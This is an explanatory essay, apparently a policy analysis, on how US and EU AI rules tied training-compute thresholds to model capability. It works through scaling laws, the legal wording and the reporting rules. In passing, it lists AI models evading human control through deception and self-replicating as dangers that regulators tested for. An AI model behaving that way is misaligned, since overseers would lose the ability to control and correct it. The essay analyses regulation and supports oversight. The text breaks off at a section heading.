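# How the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 linked training compute to AI capability

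## What does a scaling law say, and what must a legal threshold add to it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. In 2023 and 2024, officials and lawmakers wrote a figure for it into three legal texts. Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 used 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act used 10^25. A developer whose model exceeded the figure would have obligations to the government, such as providing a report or a safety assessment. Lawyers and researchers call such a figure a compute threshold. Whatever scientific support it has comes largely from scaling laws. These are curves, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute.

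A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much a model's error will fall with ten times the compute. Policymakers have to use other means to decide where to set a legal threshold and what should happen to the models above it.

### The three texts

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can reach private companies only through powers Congress has already given those agencies. This one used the Defense Production Act. It required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Secretary defined other technical conditions (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover training plans, how the finished model was protected against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. President Donald Trump revoked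 the order on January 20, 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) summarises the relevant articles. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, once the model's training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. A provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risk.

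Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The final version mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors.

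### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are total numbers of operations. They should not be confused with FLOP/s, which measures how many operations hardware performs per second.

Nobody needs to count the steps one at a time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an estimate that became standard in the field:

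C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with a fuller count for six model sizes, and the two never differed by more than about 10 per cent.

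Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure. The model's training compute is therefore almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. For part of the run, Meta used 16,384 processors, each working at about 400 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, reaching the total would take about 67 days without interruptions.

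In "mixture-of-experts" models, most of the parameters are not used for any given token, so N in the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also follows this convention. A model can therefore have a very large total parameter count and still stay under a compute threshold.

### What the researchers found

Scaling laws forecast loss, a model's average error at predicting the next token. Loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next.

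Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased model size, data or compute, provided the other two weren't limiting. When compute was allocated optimally, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. They also concluded that a developer with a bigger compute budget should use most of it to train a bigger model and only a little to train on more text.

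Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, revised that advice. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for every model, which made short runs on less data look worse than they had to be. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the data. A compute threshold would not distinguish between the two models, yet Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice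 exam across dozens of subjects.

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible error, set by the unpredictability of human text. The term A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

It is now possible to ask what the formula gives at the two legal thresholds. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, a larger model means less data, so there is one best split, and it makes N proportional to C^0.45 and D proportional to C^0.55. At 10^25 FLOP the best split is about 117 billion parameters and 14.3 trillion tokens. The size term then comes to 0.070 and the data term to 0.085, and adding the floor gives a loss of 1.845. The same working for other budgets gives this:

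| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.005 | 0.315 |
| 10^24 | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1.911 | 0.221 |
| 10^25 | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1.845 | 0.155 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.799 | 0.109 |
| 10^27 | 935 billion | 178 trillion | 1.767 | 0.077 |

The predicted loss falls from about 1.85 at the European threshold to about 1.80 at the American one. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token (a geometric mean) rises from 15.8 to 16.5 per cent, which looks like a very small gain. The change looks large when measured against the floor, because the error that training can still remove falls by 30 per cent. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

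The formula also does not identify a level of compute at which a law should begin to apply. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the loss above the floor by the same factor, about 1.42, whether the step is from 10^23 to 10^24 or from 10^26 to 10^27. The curve has no bend at 10^25, at 10^26 or at another threshold a lawmaker might choose, such as 3 × 10^24.

The predicted losses are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. The largest of the nine fixed budgets in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' main experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the European threshold is more than 3,000 times larger. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the original data from a published chart and found that the original constants fit it badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants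 give a loss of 1.912 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.880 at 10^26. At 10^25, the losses predicted by the original and corrected constants differ by 0.066, which is more than the difference in loss between the two legal thresholds under either set. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits well within the range of the runs used to fit it, but that its forecasts get worse as the target run gets larger.

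Kaplan and colleagues expected their power laws to break down at or before about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, because two of the laws contradicted each other there. They estimated that this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Both legal thresholds are above the top of that range.

Scaling laws are still useful. Meta fitted its own version on runs of at most 10^22 FLOP and used it to plan Llama 3.1 405B. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very near what Meta trained. But Meta was using the curves for their intended purpose, which is to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

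### From compute to a legal duty

A lawmaker has to take four steps to get from a quantity of compute to a legal duty: from compute to loss, from loss to general performance, from general performance to hazardous capability, and from hazardous capability to the duty. Heim and Koessler describe much the same chain, in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They add that none of these correlations is perfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

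Only the step from compute to loss is a scaling law in the strict sense. The curve assumes one kind of model, one kind of data and one training method. It also assumes that the developer splits the compute well between model size and training data, which many developers deliberately don't do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and that a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a small model trained for much longer, because it is cheap to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is one example. *UberWeb* lists it with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For those numbers, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 1.93, which a well-split run would reach with about a third of the compute. This is only an illustration, because the real model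 used different data. A legal threshold counts the total number of operations, regardless of how the developer splits them.

People care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write a working program or answer a medical question. Capability here means performance on such tasks. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would translate into better results on language tasks, and wrote that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

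Meta's researchers faced the same gap in forecasting test scores for Llama 3.1 405B, and they filled it with a second fit. They first related training compute to the probability that models gave to the correct answers on a test. They then related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, using an S-shaped curve and adding data from the older Llama 2 models. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low, so loss can be used to predict performance, at least for a known test. The steep part of an S-shaped curve may be a better place for a legal threshold than any point on the loss curve, but it comes at a different amount of compute for each test, so a lawmaker would first have to decide which test matters.

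The tests that matter for these laws are tests of dangerous performance, and the Federal Register text of the executive order gives three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A high score on school science questions does not show that a model can do any of these. The argument for inferring dangerous abilities from such scores is that skills are general and many are dual-use, so a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at breaking into computers. This is reasonable, but it assumes a relationship between abilities that the loss formula does not describe.

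Choosing a legal duty is not mainly a technical question. Even if everyone agreed on how likely a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was to help somebody build a weapon, they could still disagree about whether that likelihood justified a report, an audit or a ban. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments could cope. Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. Under that rule, regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but should mostly rely on tests of the models themselves to decide what happens afterwards. A law that set heavy final duties by compute alone would need a much stronger case for every step in the argument from compute to legal duty.

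### Why a lawmaker might want compute anyway

Hazardous capability is hard to regulate directly because nobody can test a model before it exists, and some precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, must be in place during training. *Recital 111* of the AI Act also acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after it is on the market.

The compute figure is available much earlier. A developer plans N and D before a large run starts, because the run occupies thousands of processors for weeks. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B to suit a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so it had a good estimate of the final count before training began. The executive order made use of this by having companies report planned training as well as training under way.

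Heim and Koessler list several other advantages. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the processors can check it without seeing the developer's data or model design. It is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model, whereas a developer can often lower a score on a particular test without losing much real ability. Finally, compute tracks the cost of training. At an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor, they estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves small firms and university groups alone. That last advantage has little to do with danger, and a lawmaker could favour a compute threshold for that reason alone, without much faith in scaling laws.

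There is still disagreement about which computation to count. Recital 111 includes the computation spent on fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and on generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that scaling laws describe only that run, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute of the models they knew of in 2024. If a developer puts a large share of its compute into later training, the choice of what to count can determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

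### Which words bind

Statements about compute carry different legal weight depending on where they appear. The AI Act's articles contain its binding rules, including the 10^25 presumption. The recitals, which are numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the lawmakers' reasons. Judges use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself or override an article. Recital 111 describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A provider whose model crosses the threshold cannot escape the presumption by quoting that phrase, and has to use the means of rebuttal in the articles.

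An American bill may open with legislative findings, which state the facts the legislature relies on. Legislators vote on the findings with the rest of the bill, and if the bill becomes law, the findings become part of it. Courts can use them to interpret the operative sections, but the findings themselves are not enforceable.

A bill analysis ranks lower because California legislators do not vote on it; committee staff write it to explain a bill before the vote. California courts sometimes consult these analyses to determine the purpose of an ambiguous statute. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its findings and analyses have no statute to explain. They now serve as a record of what the legislature declared about AI models and what staff told its members before they voted.

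## What did Executive Order 14110 assume about compute and capability?

Executive Order 14110 defined the models it targeted by their capabilities but used compute to decide which ones companies had to report. The order gives no reason for treating compute as a proxy for capability, so its assumptions must be inferred from the wording. The relevant passages are Section 3(k), which defines a "dual-use foundation model"; Section 4.2(b), which contains the reporting thresholds; and Section 4.2(c), which concerns foreign customers of American cloud companies.

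### A definition without compute

Section 3(k), as printed in the Federal Register, covers models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of its training data, so nobody has to label examples). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

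That last requirement narrows the definition most, since an ordinary large language model meets all the others. The phrase about modification covers models whose dangerous skills appear only after some fine-tuning. Under the definition's closing sentence, a model still qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from those skills. Anyone applying Section 3(k) would therefore need to do a lot of testing to learn what the underlying model could do with its safeguards off and after further training.

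The only measure of scale in the definition is the parameter count, and it is a loose one. Llama 3.1 405B passes it easily, but so does Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used far less compute. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 20 billion parameters would need about 833 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than fifty times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. In practice, almost any language model above 10^26 operations would have tens of billions of parameters, but many models of that size are trained with far less compute.

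### The reporting trigger

Section 4.2(a) required reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The word "potential" was probably unavoidable, because a company cannot know what a model will do before training it. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined them, the duty applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences.

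The interim rule's compute threshold could miss models that met the definition of a dual-use foundation model and cover models that did not. Suppose testers had found that Llama 3.1 405B could substantially help a novice make a nerve agent. It would have met the definition, but the interim rule would not have required a report because Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which was below the threshold. Suppose instead that a company had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only forecasts the weather. That model would not have met the definition, but the rule would have applied because it covered "any model" above the threshold.

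The weather company could argue that the reporting requirements cover only potential dual-use foundation models, and that the compute threshold narrows this group instead of replacing it. The order's wording allows this reading, but it would have required each company to judge whether its own model was potentially dangerous, and avoiding that judgement is one of the main reasons to use a compute threshold. The order had no procedure for settling the question, and nothing like the rebuttal that the EU AI Act allows.

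The order's statement of purpose, definitions and safety provisions don't explain why compute should decide who reports, or why the threshold should be 10^26. The principles in Section 2(a) point towards testing instead, and call for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Section 2(b) mentions computing power, but as one of the assets that dominant firms might use against their competitors.

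The timetable is probably the best explanation for the order's use of a compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days, until July 26, to issue guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behaviour in a model) and to launch work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities. The Department of Energy also had 270 days to plan its own tools for detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats. So for about six months, the government would have been collecting reports on dangerous models without an agreed method of recognising one, whereas a count of training operations was available from the first day.

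On this reading, the drafters treated compute as a placeholder, which fits the word "until" and the instruction to keep revising the conditions. They still had to assume that, in the meantime, the models most worth watching would be the ones that used the most compute. That assumption is much weaker than the claim that 10^26 operations make a model dangerous. The duty attached to it was also fairly light, because a company had to report but did not need permission to train or release anything.

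The reports were also meant to contain evidence about capability. Until the new guidelines arrived, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. Compute determined which companies had to report, and the test results would give officials some information about the models. Heim and Koessler later recommended a similar approach. But the interim rule did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had run none had no results to hand over.

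Some of the order's counting rules are imprecise. The thresholds include integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have avoided them by training in integer arithmetic. But Section 3(m) defines a floating-point operation as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, and an assignment merely stores a value. Read literally, this gives a higher total than 6ND, which leaves assignments out. The order does not supply a counting method, so two careful companies near a threshold could have reached different answers about whether they had crossed it. The interim threshold also fits poorly with the duty to report planned activities, because it refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a planned model has not been trained yet.

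### The lower figure for biology

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, which implies that the drafters thought the danger from a given amount of compute depends on the training data.

Scaling laws support them on this. The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula come from models of text, and researchers would need to fit new ones for models of proteins or DNA. They also couldn't sensibly compare losses across the two fields, because DNA has an alphabet of four letters while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

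The drafters may have set a lower threshold for biological models for either of two reasons. They may have thought that a model trained only on biological sequences becomes dangerous with less compute than a general model, because all of its training goes into one hazardous subject. Or they may have noticed that biological models in 2023 were much smaller than the leading language models, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them. In that case, the threshold mainly identifies the largest models in each field and is a weak indicator of how dangerous they are. The order does not contain enough information to show which reason the drafters had.

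The order's schedule shows that the 10^23 threshold was a guess, set before the research that officials would later need to check it. In Section 4.4, President Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to report within 180 days on which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. He also gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of how AI could increase biological risks, including the risks from models trained on biological data. The threshold was due to take effect after 90 days, 30 days before the deadline for signing that contract.

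The biological threshold also fits poorly with Section 3(k), which requires a dual-use foundation model to be trained on "broad data" and applicable across a wide range of contexts. A model trained on protein sequences may not meet either requirement. Some models above the 10^23 threshold would therefore have fallen outside the definition, however dangerous they were, but the drafters seem to have wanted them reported anyway.

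The order also leaves "primarily" undefined. If a company had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, 40 per cent of them on biological sequences and the rest on ordinary text, the biological share alone would have been 3.6 × 10^25 operations, 360 times the biological threshold. But on the natural reading, the company would not have had to report the model, because most of the training data was not biological and the total was below 10^26.

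### What the cluster figure amounts to

Under Section 4.2(b), organisations also had to report large computing clusters. A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, if the network between them ran at more than 100 gigabits per second, and if the whole had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Dividing a model's training compute by this rate gives a time:

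t = C / (R × u)

Here t is the length of the training run, C is the training compute, R is the cluster's theoretical maximum rate, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that maximum the cluster achieves. At full utilisation, 10^26 operations at 10^20 per second take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters are slower, because processors wait for data from memory and from one another, and machines break down. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30 per cent, it takes about 39 days. Both percentages are assumptions, but 40 is reasonable because Meta got 400 trillion operations per second from each of its H100s, about 40 per cent of the chip's peak of roughly 990 trillion at 16-bit precision. A cluster at the threshold could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 operations in about a month.

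A cluster would need about 100,000 H100 processors to reach the order's reporting threshold. The 16,384 that Meta used for part of the Llama 3.1 405B run had a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, a sixth of the threshold. At the speed Meta achieved, they would have needed about 177 days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. A company could therefore have trained a reportable model without owning a reportable cluster. Under the cluster rule, officials would have learned of organisations that could do such a run in weeks, but not of some that would take half a year. The number of processors needed also depends on numerical precision, which the order does not specify. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so at 8-bit precision roughly 50,000 would be enough.

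The cluster rule is almost irrelevant to biological models, because a much smaller cluster can train a model that reaches their threshold of 10^23 operations. A cluster at the rule's own threshold would complete that many operations in about 17 minutes at its theoretical peak, but about a hundred H100s running at Meta's speed could do so in a month. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, this would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The drafters evidently gave up the advantage of exempting such small groups when they set the threshold for biology.

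### Models "considered" to have capabilities

The order goes furthest in Section 4.2(c), where Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations for American cloud companies. The companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

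Commerce was to determine which models had such capabilities. Until it did, under Section 4.2(c)(iii), a model "shall be considered to have potential capabilities" of this kind if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the thresholds for speed and networking.

Section 4.2(b) uses compute only to decide which models a company must report, while Section 4.2(c)(iii) uses it to settle, as a matter of law, what a model may be able to do. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, which means the law treats something as true whether or not it is. The order gave neither the cloud company nor its customer a way to object that a particular model could not write code. The imaginary weather model would count as a potential cyber threat if a foreign customer trained it on a big enough cluster.

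The provision is hard to fault as a claim about general language models, mainly because it is so weak. Almost any model that can write software has "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for an attack. But this also makes the provision a poor argument for the threshold, since many models trained with far less than 10^26 operations could write software too, and it gives no reason to consider them different.

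Because of the cluster condition, the provision would not apply if a foreign laboratory trained a model across two data centres, neither of which reached 10^20 operations per second. Yet the finished model might be identical to one trained in a single building. The location of the machines cannot explain what a model can do. But a cloud company knows where its machines are, how many a customer has rented and for how long, even when it has no idea what the customer is training. So the provision makes more sense as a description of the cloud orders that officials wanted reported than as a theory of cyber capability.

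The drafters probably wrote Section 4.2(c) as a statement about capability because of the legal powers it relied on. The reporting duty for American developers relied on the Defense Production Act, but Section 4.2(c) relied on a national emergency over malicious foreign cyber activity and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during an emergency. To use those powers over a training run, the drafters needed to connect the run with malicious cyber activity. The phrase "shall be considered" makes that connection without requiring evidence about each model.

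### The proposed rules

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, then published the proposal for developers in September, as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have put the reporting duty into regulations, with conditions chosen by Commerce. Companies would have reported every quarter on models above 10^26 operations, including their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). This requirement would have removed the problem with the words "was trained". Companies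 would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains.

Commerce's proposal raised the interim network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have narrowed the set of clusters that counted. It kept the thresholds of 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 operations for models. Commerce could have replaced the interim threshold for models with something closer to Section 3(k), such as a test result, but it chose to keep using compute.

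When it announced the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would help ensure that AI systems were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. These are good reasons for the government to want information about powerful models, but they don't help anyone choose between thresholds of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27. They would also apply to a dangerous model below the threshold.

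Commerce did not finalise either rule while the order was in force. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the developer rule as a proposal in November 2024, two months before President Trump took office.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some papers mistakenly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, probably because that order told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a later order, confirms that Trump signed 14179 on January 23, three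 days after the revocation.

The interim thresholds and the presidential instruction behind the two proposed rules ended with the order. California legislators had already borrowed the 10^26 figure for SB 1047.

### The 2026 order: testing instead of compute

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets no threshold for compute, parameter count or training cost. Section 3(a) requires several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

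Developers who volunteer to take part may ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The White House pulled an earlier version of the order on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). That draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days of access.

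Officials who test directly for cyber capability don't have to infer danger from compute. They could do this in 2026 partly because they already had a capable model to test. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber skills, had come to dominate discussion in the government. In 2023, Biden's drafters were mostly trying to prepare for models that did not exist yet.

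A benchmark shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, and an attacker with more time may get more. Officials still have to decide which score is too high, as they once had to choose a number of operations. The NSA's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, whereas Section 3(k) also mentioned weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. Biden's order also asked companies about training runs still under way, and benchmark results usually come too late to help protect those.

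Unlike a voluntary test, compute also gave officials a way to identify which companies to approach, even if those companies did not want to be found. The Congressional Research Service warns that the new arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Developers may still feel some pressure to join. The order mentions no penalty for staying out, but Arnold & Porter expect that agencies could create incentives to take part. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

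Another drawback is that the new threshold is secret. Any developer could calculate 6ND and compare it with 10^26, and so could a journalist if the developer had published the model's size and training data. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out what the new threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. She accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since publishing it could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. But the same secrecy would also hide a badly chosen threshold.

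The agencies had until August 1, 2026, to finish. Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model. On August 3 the White House said that the framework was complete. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the White House would not release the framework itself, although it was unclassified. The White House had still not released it by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA might still privately use training compute to decide which models to test first, and the signed order neither requires nor forbids this.

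## What does the EU AI Act say training compute shows?

European lawmakers, unlike the drafters of Executive Order 14110, explained why they used training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The rule itself, in Article 51(2), omits this qualification. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk.

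### The claims in Recital 111

The recital starts from the claim that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". This is almost true by definition, rather than a finding about cause and effect, because Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". If thousands of employers used a small model that gave biased advice about job applicants, the harm could be widespread. But weak and strong models can both cause this harm, so it is hard to call it specific to high-impact capabilities. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on the provisional agreement, raises the question of whether the definition would exclude familiar risks of smaller models even after those risks had become systemic.

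Under this definition, no evidence could show that a weak model poses a systemic risk. Researchers could still test whether strong models cause the kinds of harm Article 3(65) lists, such as damage to public health, security or fundamental rights. The recital assumes that strong models might cause such harms.

The same passage of the recital gives another ground for classifying a model, "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". This doesn't follow from the claim about capabilities, since a mediocre model could have a hundred million users. The draft of 28 November 2023, printed in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), helps explain the phrase. It made reach a separate route to classification, presumed for models with at least 10,000 registered business users. Negotiators had removed that route from the article by the next draft, *Compromise proposal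 on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which survives in an unofficial copy with a file name dated 6 December. In the final Act, user numbers are only one of the factors the Commission considers when deciding whether to classify a particular model.

The recital describes training compute as an approximation of capabilities "according to the state of the art at the time of entry into force", which was August 2024. Even if the link between compute and capability had weakened by 2026, the sentence would still be an accurate account of what people believed then. The phrase "one of the relevant approximations" also allows for better ones. The sentence does not claim that compute approximates risk.

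The claim is therefore modest and easy to accept. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling results are enough to support it for models built in similar ways. They also found that Chinchilla and Gopher scored very differently despite using equal compute, but this does not refute the claim, because an approximation can be wrong about particular models.

The lawmakers then wrote that "therefore" the Act should set an initial threshold. Using training compute as an approximation of capability gives some reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't help in choosing the number. The figure 10^25 does not appear in the recital, and the same argument would support 10^23 or 10^27 equally well.

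The recital also calls for adjusting the threshold over time, and mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons. Better algorithms give a developer more capability from the same number of operations, so a regulator who wanted to catch a fixed level of capability would lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10^25 operations, but doesn't increase the capability they get from each one. That would justify raising the threshold only if the purpose were to single out a few leading models. The lawmakers did not state which way they expected the figure to move.

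### Is an approximation a strong predictor?

Near the end of the recital, the lawmakers wrote that thresholds and benchmarks "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". That is a much higher standard than being an approximation, which may predict these things only weakly.

Training compute is a poor predictor of generality, because a developer could use as much of it on a weather model as on a language model. This matters little in practice, since Article 51 covers only general-purpose models.

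How well a compute threshold identifies the most capable models depends on which models exist. Even a crude measure can work well if the leading models are far ahead of the rest. In a December 2023 statement on the Act, Hacker (2023) wrote that, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 and Gemini were among the strongest models of the time, so the threshold would have identified frontier models quite well. But this is a very small sample, and any threshold between these models and the next largest would have picked out the same ones. A threshold also predicts capability less well as more developers of varying skill cross it.

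The claim that compute strongly predicts risk has the weakest support. It also assumes that general performance leads to hazardous capability and that hazardous capability leads to harm, and the recital contains nothing to support either assumption.

The fairest reading of the recital is probably that the finished system of thresholds and benchmarks has to predict strongly, and that compute was just the lawmakers' starting point. They called the threshold "initial" and wanted the Commission to add benchmarks. If so, the Act began with a measure below its own standard. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, still has compute as the only measure in the presumption.

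### How the articles turn the reason into a rule

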